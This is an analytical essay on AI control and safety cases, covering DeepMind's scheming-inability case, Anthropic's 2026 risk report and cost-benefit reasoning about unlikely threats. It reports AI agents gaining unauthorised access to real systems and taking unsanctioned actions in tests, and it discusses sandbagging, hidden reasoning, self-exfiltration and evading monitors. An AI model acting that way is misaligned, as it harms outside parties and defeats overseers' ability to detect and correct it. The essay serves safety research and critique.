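*AI control* is the design of safeguards meant to work even if the model is misaligned and tries to defeat them. Designers assume from the start that the model has bad intentions, as cryptographers do with the adversary in a security game.

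To test the safeguards, a team of people plays the part of the misaligned model. Balesni and colleagues note that the test is good evidence only if the team is better at defeating the safeguards than the model would be, and has a real incentive to succeed. The safeguards also have to stay effective for as long as the company uses the model.

Imperfect safeguards can still be useful if causing harm takes many steps. Suppose that safeguards catch 90% of harmful actions, and that the developer stops the model the first time they catch one. A plan that needs five harmful actions would then succeed with a probability of

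*(1/10)^5 = 1 in 100,000*

If each harmful action has a separate 1 in 10 chance of going uncaught, a plan that needs five such actions would succeed 1 time in 100,000, while a plan that needs only one would succeed 1 time in 10. But if a single blind spot hides all five actions, the longer plan may be no harder than the shorter one. Control is therefore more convincing for work in which no single action could be disastrous.

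AI control differs most from encryption in what the defender assumes about the attacker's abilities. Encryption relies on a hardness assumption that covers every feasible attacker, and designers can leave an enormous margin because adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key. AI developers measure the abilities of a particular model, and the margin may be small. They also work to increase many of those abilities, because a model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful.

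Those abilities can grow quickly. Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked to speed up the code for training a small model, made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. An argument that safeguards would contain the earlier model gives little reason to think they would contain the later one. The evidence developers rely on can also get worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

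A control argument therefore needs an expiry condition, such as a level of ability at which the developer must test the safeguards again or stop using the model. Encryption can expire too, but an AI developer's own training makes the potential adversary more capable, which does not usually happen in cryptography.

### Arguing that the model is honest

A different approach is to argue that training has made the model honest enough to trust. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. During training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, a human judges the debate, and the systems receive rewards accordingly. If honesty is the best strategy in this game, a system that plays it well should be mostly honest. The developer would have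 to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play.
2. At that level of play, it makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training while the system is in use keeps its error rate below a set limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first three claims form an improbability argument that the system will rarely be dishonest. The fourth is conditional, because it assumes that some answers will be bad and limits the damage they can do. It holds only if the stakes are low, meaning that the most damage one bad decision could do, multiplied by the number of decisions made before retraining can correct the problem, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision could waste at most $1,000 of research and retraining takes effect after 500 decisions, the total loss is at most $500,000. A large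 company may accept that loss, but no similar limit applies if one decision could release a dangerous model.

Debate might keep working for longer than control, because the critic can be as capable as the system it criticises. But a debater might win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. A scheming model might also avoid certain good strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them. The developer would need evidence that this was not happening, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get it. They do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument for alignment this way.

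### Objections to relying on control

Control may fail against models that are far more capable than people. No team of testers could stand in for such a model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for overseeing stronger systems with weaker ones might not work once the stronger systems are superhuman. Supporters can reply that control is meant for earlier models. Some leading developers plan to use AI to do much of their safety research, and control could make that work harder to sabotage. This is a good reason to use control now, but control helps in the long run only if the research succeeds before the safeguards become inadequate, or if developers are willing to wait until it does.

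Control is also burdensome. A deployed model can take too many actions for trusted people to practically review them all, and restrictions make a model less useful. Developers can reduce the burden by saving the strictest safeguards for the most dangerous work and using less capable models for simple tasks. Developers facing competition may still cut safeguards too much, especially if the safeguards have never caught anything. That could be because the model is aligned or because the safeguards fail to detect its harmful actions.

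A third worry is that safety cases give false comfort. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A company that has to argue that its product is safe may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Engineers have long used the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve a decision already made. Feakins and his co-authors, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, recognise the danger but reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development.

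### What safety engineers found missing

Feakins and colleagues argue that most AI safety cases do not do this. In their view, AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but not enough of the method. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases tend to start when the model is finished and rely on testers having found nothing wrong. This approach is particularly weak if scheming is possible.

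Google DeepMind provided a detailed example in 2025, when it published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* describes tests of two abilities that the company considers necessary for scheming. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about the model's own circumstances. In the safety case, the company argued that a misaligned model would need both abilities to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of them. This is an improbability argument of the first kind in the 2024 framework.

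Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's argument that its AI is incapable of scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) praises the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument but identifies gaps in nearly every part of it.

They first disputed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got through ordinary checks without anyone having to hide it.

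CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves because the safety case did not. Both incidents show that the safety case could not simply assume that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. They were accidents, though, so they do not show how often a model with poor stealth could get a harmful change approved on purpose.

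The reviewers then asked how much more likely the test results were if the company's claims were true than if they were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The company had not ruled out sandbagging by the model. It also had not made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search.

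The safety case also relied on a comparison with human employees, whom ordinary oversight usually stops from doing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues object that AI systems work faster, produce more than people can realistically check, and are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time. Copies of one model may all share the same hidden goal, whereas 1,000 employees would each have to turn against their company separately. The reviewers also wanted the company to state in the safety case what would make it invalid, because the company was trying to improve some of the abilities it claimed the model lacked.

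These criticisms are strongest if the company used the safety case to decide whether to deploy Gemini, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had. As research, the safety case stated its assumptions clearly enough for others to challenge them, as a good argument should.

Some evaluators now want to start testing much earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside a company long before release, so testing the finished version may come too late. In October Apollo listed four claims that it thinks developers must be able to make: training did not reward attempts to undermine the developer's control, strong tests found no tendency to make such attempts, the model made none during internal use, and the developer would have detected any reasoning about them. The first three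 are improbability arguments. The fourth supports the others, because without it a developer could not tell whether a clean record was real.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining these questions. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, so outsiders should be able to see which parts of the company the staff could not check.

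## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, argument by argument

DeepMind's safety case for Gemini rested on a single improbability argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, makes eight claims about misalignment, using both improbability and conditional arguments. The 186-page report also covers AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons.

The two most capable models it covers are Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, which Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff use both heavily for coding and for generating data. The danger is that a model with this kind of access might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that leads to catastrophe later. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, which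 fall into four pairs. A misaligned model could:

- hold back effort on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects;
- plant flaws in code or in training data to help later misaligned models;
- copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic;
- undermine research at other AI companies, or decisions in major governments.

### How Anthropic divides the risk

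Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of one computation in one situation, not of a whole model. A computation is misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for its models. It counts even if nobody can observe it. For example, a model that plans a deception while giving a harmless answer is misaligned at that moment.

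Misalignment is *known* if there is reason to think it probably exists, and otherwise *unknown*. It is *pervasive* if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. An example is a model inclined to deceive its developer on any task. Misalignment is *context-dependent* if it occurs only under conditions so narrow that tests could miss them, such as when the model is working on a certain kind of safety research. It is *severe* if it could contribute to any of the eight pathways.

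The main calculation adds up three kinds of misalignment:

*risk = risk from known + risk from unknown pervasive + risk from unknown context-dependent*

Each of the three is the product of probability, harm and the fraction of harm left unmitigated. The table paraphrases the eight claims and shows which factor each one limits.

| Claim | Kind of argument | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Both | Supports most of the other claims |
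| 2. Known misalignment does little expected harm | Conditional | Harm |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Improbability | Probability |
| 4. Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Both, but mostly improbability | Probability × harm |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Conditional | Unmitigated fraction |
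| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from pervasive misalignment | Conditional | Unmitigated fraction |
| 7. The eight pathways cover the important dangers | Improbability | Harm by other routes |
| 8. Deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk | Both | Misalignment that somebody caused on purpose |

### Pervasive misalignment that nobody has found

Anthropic makes no claim about how much harm unknown pervasive misalignment would do, so its argument depends on Claims 3 and 6. It gives four reasons for Claim 3:

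1. Its earlier models came from similar training and showed no severe pervasive misalignment.
2. Its researchers have produced pervasively misaligned models, but only by trying to, and the bad behaviour was easy to spot.
3. The training of these particular models probably did not produce misalignment that stayed out of sight until the models were in use.
4. Its alignment tests gave such misalignment many chances to appear, and it did not.

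Anthropic judges the misalignment "unlikely" based on either the track record of its earlier models or its alignment tests alone, and only "somewhat unlikely" based on either its experiments or its training process alone. It reaches "very unlikely" by combining all four. That is reasonable if the four reasons could fail independently, but the track record and the alignment tests could fail together. Both treat an absence of visible misalignment as evidence, so models that could hide it would undermine both.

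The commentator Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3 under Anthropic's definitions but doubts some of the support for it. Anthropic concedes that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, but argues that this only partly undermines the test results. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them a good deal, especially in the case that matters, where the model is dangerously misaligned.

Anthropic's case that pervasive misalignment won't cause harm rests mostly on Claim 3, that the misalignment does not exist, because Claim 6 offers little protection if Claim 3 is wrong. Anthropic says only that Claim 6 is "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm, compared with "likely" for other kinds of misalignment. Mowshowitz rejects even this, because pervasive misalignment that got through training and testing would already have gone undetected. His objection is not quite decisive, since a model that passed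 its tests may still be caught when it acts, but whatever hid the problem from the testers might well hide the action too.

### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Anthropic defines covert capabilities as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight the company relies on. It looked at whether its models could reason without writing their thoughts down, keep something out of their written reasoning, disguise an action's purpose, and misbehave only at carefully chosen moments. It found them poor at these things.

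This supports the improbability argument because finding no signs of misalignment is reassuring only if misalignment would leave signs. It also supports the conditional argument because monitors can stop only behavior they detect. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without Claim 1, and the first limitation it lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

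One mistake can affect both factors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that if Claim 1 is true, unknown pervasive misalignment has a 1% probability and half of the harm would get past the safeguards. If Claim 1 is false, clean test results are much weaker evidence against misalignment, so the probability is 10%, and 95% of the harm would get past the safeguards.

*Claim 1 true: 1% × 50% = 0.5% of the possible harm*

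*Claim 1 false: 10% × 95% = 9.5% of the possible harm*

The risk is 19 times higher. Most of the increase comes from the probability, which rises tenfold, while the unmitigated fraction only rises from 50% to 95%. That fraction could not rise much because the safeguards were stopping only half of the harm to begin with.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false. The expected risk is

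*90% × 0.5% + 10% × 9.5% = 1.4%*

This is nearly three times the risk if Claim 1 is certainly true, and about two-thirds of it comes from the case in which the claim is false. Averaging each factor separately gives a probability of 1.9% and an unmitigated fraction of 54.5%. Multiplying those gives only 1.04%, which is too low because both factors are higher when the claim is false.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now and expects it to become less true as models improve. His main doubt is about the evidence, which comes largely from tests that a model with strong covert capabilities could sandbag.

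### Known and context-dependent misalignment

Claim 2 starts from misalignment that Anthropic has seen. Its models sometimes do objectionable things to complete a task, but the company found no sign that they had any goal beyond doing the task well, so it expects little catastrophic harm. Anthropic cautioned that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect and that it had not yet reviewed the records of a serious incident in British testing.

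The arguments for Claim 4 are weaker versions of those for Claim 3, because behaviour that appears only in rare conditions is easier to miss. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough. For this last point, it supposes that the model is misaligned.

Mowshowitz finds these arguments weak and mostly an appeal to experience. He also objects to treating context-dependent misalignment as the milder problem, because the misalignment might appear when the model is confident it is not in a test, or when it has enough power to gain a lot.

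Claim 5 then argues that safeguards would probably stop the harm. For damage that Anthropic could reverse, the argument has four steps:

1. A model would have to make many attempts to do serious harm.
2. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models.
3. The monitoring would detect at least one of them.
4. Anthropic would then act in time.

If each step has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, all four hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so four very likely steps can leave a third of the harm unmitigated. Mowshowitz worries more specifically about detection, because Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour. Spotting one attempt is useful only if somebody can tell it apart from ordinary misbehaviour.

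Many attempts don't help if the first success is irreversible, as it might be if a model copied itself to outside computers. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably detect and contain such an escape. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from escaping, and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would turn out well. On harm through outside customers, Anthropic says those customers use the models less, and more conservatively, than its own staff do.

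Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, has also raised the possibility that misalignment could spread during deployment. Copies of a model often leave notes, code and instructions for each other. If one copy picked up a harmful aim in unusual circumstances and passed it on, a rare problem could become common after testing ended. It could also spread to safeguards, because Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor other Claude models. The track record of earlier models and tests before deployment would provide little evidence about this risk, so a risk assessment has to consider how copies influence each other in use.

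### Claims about everything else

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are the ones that matter. Anthropic supports it largely by saying that it thought hard about the question. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but says that answers to the eight listed dangers are good evidence about unlisted ones only if nobody designed the answers with those eight in mind. The threat model also focuses on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work. Mowshowitz thinks this leaves out harm that a model causes incidentally while pursuing something else.

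Under Claim 8, Anthropic argues that it would be hard to deliberately make a model misaligned without being detected, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. The first is a conditional argument and the second is an improbability argument. Mowshowitz replies that someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and accidentally cause something much worse.

He also points out that Anthropic rates the risk under Claim 8 as low rather than very low. The overall risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not be very low even if the other claims were perfect.

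### The incidents that moved the rating

Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. It said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

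In one of the incidents, AI agents from OpenAI, a competitor, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chris Painter, president of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, discussed the case before a US Senate subcommittee in September. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) placed it among patterns seen across the industry. Anthropic said the breach had made it less confident that severe misalignment arises only when researchers try to create it. That weakens Claim 3 even though none of Anthropic's models took part.

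Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then looked for similar problems of its own in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had made this false.

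In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a group of transcripts that the search had missed, including one with a fourth incident from January. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan picked out and found no further cases as serious.

The British incident is harder to blame on a configuration error, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. The models, tasks and definitions differed, so this rate is not directly comparable with three or four incidents in 141,000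 transcripts, but it does show that a very low rate in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that the company had told Congress the incidents reflected the configuration error, not misaligned goals, and had later backed away from that claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published at the end of August, attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

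These incidents count against Claim 2 to some extent, because known misalignment harmed outsiders, though the harm was far from catastrophic. They bear less on Claim 1, because the transcripts recorded what the models had done, so the models had not concealed it. But evidence of the January incident had been available for about seven months before anyone found it. Claim 1 implies that a misaligned model would leave evidence, but someone still has to look for that evidence. Mowshowitz asks why a company that overlooked this should be so sure it would notice something worse. The delay does not refute Claim 5, which is mainly about Anthropic's everyday use of its models rather than tests run by outside partners, but it is a reason to lower the estimated chance of detection.

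### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

The conditional argument in the section on biological weapons fails more clearly. Anthropic grants that some people will try to misuse its models, and relies on classifiers, programs that block dangerous conversations, to stop them. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

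When Anthropic discovered this, it had a Claude model check every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful might have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

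Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it now considers other, undiscovered failures of this kind more likely. Its February report had not considered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic has corrected that report's rating for chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. Testing how well the classifiers recognise dangerous requests would not have revealed that they were switched off. The safeguards against misalignment could also be off without such tests revealing it, so any estimate of the fraction of harm they stop has to account for that chance.

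### How the ratings changed

Anthropic has been making arguments of this type since its 2025 pilot. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed that summer at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argued first that earlier experience and training gave little reason to expect sabotage, second that the alignment tests had found no dangerous goals, and third that the model could not have undermined those tests. The company's *Risk Report* from the same month began its case in the same way. By August, Anthropic had expanded the third argument into Claim 1, which also covers monitoring, making it easier to see that the test results depend on this claim.

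In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It already examined hidden reasoning and the ability to keep secrets. Three days later, the company issued a corrected version, which clarified that people had tried to defeat only one key part of the monitoring system. Readers of the original could have thought the safeguards had passed a harder test than they had.

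The risk levels are imprecise, since the April rating had the risk rising but still "very low". Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic doesn't strictly define the levels, and he would call the August risk medium. Without numbers, nobody can tell whether he and the company disagree about the danger or only about what to call it.

In a later document on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the rating at low for the same reason as in August, although these models had the strongest hacking abilities of any it had released.

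### What the reviewers made of it

For the first review, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5, a Claude model, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes, pointed out its own conflict of interest, and judged the draft candid and largely faithful.

Claude also made criticisms that Anthropic published and called fair. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked in, which made part of the argument "more reassuring than the full record supports". This matters for Claim 3 because a model trained on its own tests may do well on them without being any safer. Anthropic had also entirely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment. Claude also disclosed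 that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the rating.

A review by a possibly misaligned model is weak evidence that the model is aligned, but its criticisms are useful because people can check them.

METR's staff examined the same material in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz summarizes METR as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk was low. That agreement has some value, but reviewers who see only the company's account cannot tell whether a safeguard was actually running. Anthropic has agreed to a separate METR investigation of the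 incidents in which Claude reached real systems, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the part on automated research. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk is AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. It also said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last day the report covers. If so, Anthropic's evidence about its models' covert capabilities may also go out of date sooner than the company expected.

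## When relying on a threat being unlikely is acceptable

Anthropic's argument about undiscovered, pervasive misalignment relies mostly on such misalignment being unlikely, because the company's safeguards might do little against it. Many safety decisions rest on similar arguments, since nobody can guard against every imaginable threat. To judge whether such an argument is good enough, we first need to understand why anyone would assume the worst instead.

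### Reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, lists six reasons to assume the worst case in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the essay with the imagined cryptographer. For five of them, he suggests a reply to someone who calls the threat far-fetched.

| Reason to assume the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| An adversary is looking for a way through | The harmful action is unusual, but the adversary will search for it. Show me that there is no adversary, or that it could not find such an action. |
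| A random process is choosing among mostly bad options | I don't think it is far-fetched. Let's argue about how common the bad options are. |
| A solution to the worst case also works in milder cases | It is pessimistic, but let's try to solve it unless it turns out to be impossible. |
| Work does the most good in worse-than-expected cases | I don't expect it either, but this is where I can make the most difference. |
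| Many unlikely events could each cause a failure | This one probably won't happen, but we should remove as many of them as we can. |

The remaining reason is simply that people tend to plan too optimistically.

Shlegeris bases the claim about where work does the most good on a simple model, in which the chance of success, *p*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety research advances. The benefit of a little more research is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good at 50% as at either extreme. Somebody who thinks a disaster is 10% likely should therefore prepare for a world that is worse than they expect, and somebody who thinks it is 90% likely should prepare for a better one.

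Unlikely failures add up. A reader gave the example of a former employer, a mortgage company that depended on a dozen outside services, each of which worked at least 95% of the time. If each worked exactly 95% of the time and failed independently, all twelve would be working at once only 54% of the time (0.95¹²).

Mary Phuong proposed separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus on the possibility that they will. The presence of an adversary is a reason to believe it, while wanting a general solution is only a reason to focus on it. An engineer can design for a full pipe break without expecting one. Evidence that pipes rarely break therefore doesn't show that she is wrong about them, but it may show that she should spend the money on something else.

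One reader called the list of reasons banal and found no clear thread connecting them. Another objected, more usefully, that worst-case assumptions often make a problem impossible to solve. No machine-learning method does well on every conceivable problem, so a designer has to choose which parts of the situation to treat pessimistically. This reader also doubted that anyone could make language models fully robust to attack with the methods then available. Cryptographers can usually assume a very powerful attacker because they have schemes that seem to withstand one, but designers in other fields may be unable to build anything that meets that standard.

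### Where regulators draw the line

Aviation regulators set a limit for failures that would be catastrophic, such as a loss of control that would probably destroy an airliner. In American and European guidance, each must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Regulators derived this from three figures. Accident records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about 10% of these. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures:

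*1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion*

The first two figures are based on data, but the third is arbitrary, according to the European guidance. A manufacturer can't check the result by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need over 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, which works only if they know how those failures are related.

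The rules therefore also require that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe. Even this depends on somebody recognising which failures are catastrophic. Boeing classified malfunctions of a flight-control program on its 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. The program could act on readings from one faulty sensor, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

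The NRC uses a similar cut-off for hazards outside a reactor, such as explosions at nearby factories. Designers generally don't have to account for a hazard if its chance of causing a release above the dose limits is less than about 1 in 10 million per year. Where data are too sparse for an accurate calculation, the NRC accepts about 1 in a million per year if other arguments suggest the true figure is lower.

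For aircraft flying along a nearby route, its guidance estimates the yearly chance of a crash into the plant as

*P = C × N × A / w*

where *C* is the crash rate per mile flown, *N* the number of flights per year, *A* the plant's effective area in square miles and *w* the width of the route in miles. The guidance gives a crash rate of 4 in 10 billion per mile for airliners. With 50,000 flights a year, a plant of 0.01 square miles and a route 10 miles wide, the chance is

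*(4 × 10^−10) × 50,000 × 0.01 / 10 = 2 × 10^−8, or 1 in 50 million per year*

This is well below the cut-off, and the crash rate comes from a long record of flights. But the record covers accidents, and the hijackers of 11 September 2001 chose their targets. In 2009 the NRC stopped relying on deliberate crashes being unlikely and began requiring designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit. Among other things, they have to show that either the core would stay cool or the containment would stay intact.

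The IAEA requires reactor designers to have "practically eliminated" accidents that could cause a large or early release of radioactive material. They can show either that such an accident is physically impossible or, with high confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. One example is the sudden bursting of the steel vessel that holds the core, which emergency cooling could not remedy. There have been too few failures of such vessels to estimate a rate from, so the evidence comes from the quality of the steel, how it ages and repeated inspections. Under IAEA guidance, meeting a numerical cut-off is not enough by itself.

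### What a safeguard has to earn

A fixed cut-off takes no account of what a safeguard would cost. Suppose that a safeguard costs *C* and would remove a fraction *e* of a loss *L* if the threat were real. It pays for itself on average if the probability of the threat, over the safeguard's lifetime, is greater than

*C / (e × L)*

A $10 million safeguard that would prevent 90% of a $10 billion loss pays if the threat is more than about 0.11% likely:

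*$10 million / (0.9 × $10 billion) ≈ 0.11%, or 1 in 900*

This test requires knowing only whether the threat's probability is above 0.11%. But *e* has to be the share of the loss that the safeguard would prevent against the actual threat. If an adversary could get around most of the safeguard, so that it prevented only 5% of the loss, the threshold would rise to 2%.

The test makes the choice at Fukushima look fairly easy. Suppose that waterproofing Fukushima Daiichi had cost 33 million yen, as it did at Tokai Daini, and would have prevented 90% of the 13.3 trillion yen in damages that a court later awarded. It would have paid at any probability above about

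*33 million / (0.9 × 13.3 trillion) ≈ 1 in 360,000*

In 2004 TEPCO estimated the chance of a wave reaching the main buildings at slightly under 1 in 100,000 per year. Over ten years that is nearly 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times the break-even figure. The waterproofing might have cost more or worked less well than assumed, but even with TEPCO's own low estimate, the margin was wide enough to allow for large errors.

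### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

When the possible loss is enormous, the cost test can justify giving in to an absurd threat. For example, a stranger might demand $100 and threaten to use magic to cause $1 quadrillion of harm if the victim refuses. Under this test, the victim should pay if the threat has more than a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being true. If the victim thinks it is less likely than that, the stranger can threaten greater harm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

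In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that without this exception, people who follow the usual rule of choosing the option with the best average outcome can needlessly make it very likely that they end up poor and close to death.

Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, tells a story that shows how. A devil visits someone with one year to live and offers ten happy years with a probability of 99.9%, or else immediate death. He then offers ten times as many years for another 0.1% reduction in the chance of getting them, and keeps repeating the offer. Each trade looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is

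*0.999^50,000 ≈ 2 × 10^−22*

Monton's rule prevents this, but it has one of two consequences, both of which seem wrong. Either at some point no reward, however large, can make up for a slightly lower chance, or every trade in a series can be an improvement even though the last position is not better than the first. Kosonen also shows that several principles used to defend gambling on tiny probabilities contradict each other when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, and she considers the debate unresolved.

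Another solution is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be, so that the mugger cannot keep raising the threat. In most safety decisions the loss has a practical limit anyway. A reactor accident, for example, can be extremely expensive, but describing it in more extreme terms does not increase the actual loss.

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) rejects any threshold below which a risk automatically gets special treatment. Its main objection is that whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how many people the decision covers. Suppose a chemical has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing each person exposed to it. The risk looks negligible for each person, and perhaps for each town. But if 100 million people are exposed, the expected number of deaths is 10, and at least one death is almost certain.

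If regulators applied the threshold to the whole population instead, they would have to consider future years and other chemicals that people might introduce. That is more than anyone can calculate, so the threshold would no longer save them any work. Aviation's limit has the same problem of scale. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year, and every aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour, there would be about five such accidents a year.

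Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks completely. They imagine two playground paints that are identical, except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If the risk is below the threshold, the rule treats the paints as equally good, even though the safer one is obviously better and has no downside. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who sets a possibility's probability to zero will also refuse every bet on it, however good the odds. An engineer who set the probability of a flood to zero would see no value in even the cheapest watertight door.

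Defenders have tried to repair the principle. In a reply, Aven and Seif call it a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) answer them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* One possible repair is to ignore a small risk only when the evidence that it is small is strong. This would have helped at Fukushima, where the evidence was weak. However, Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued in 2020 that their objections apply whatever level of certainty the threshold operates at. For example, if the chemical kills one person in 10 million, it still causes the ten deaths, however strong the evidence for that rate is.

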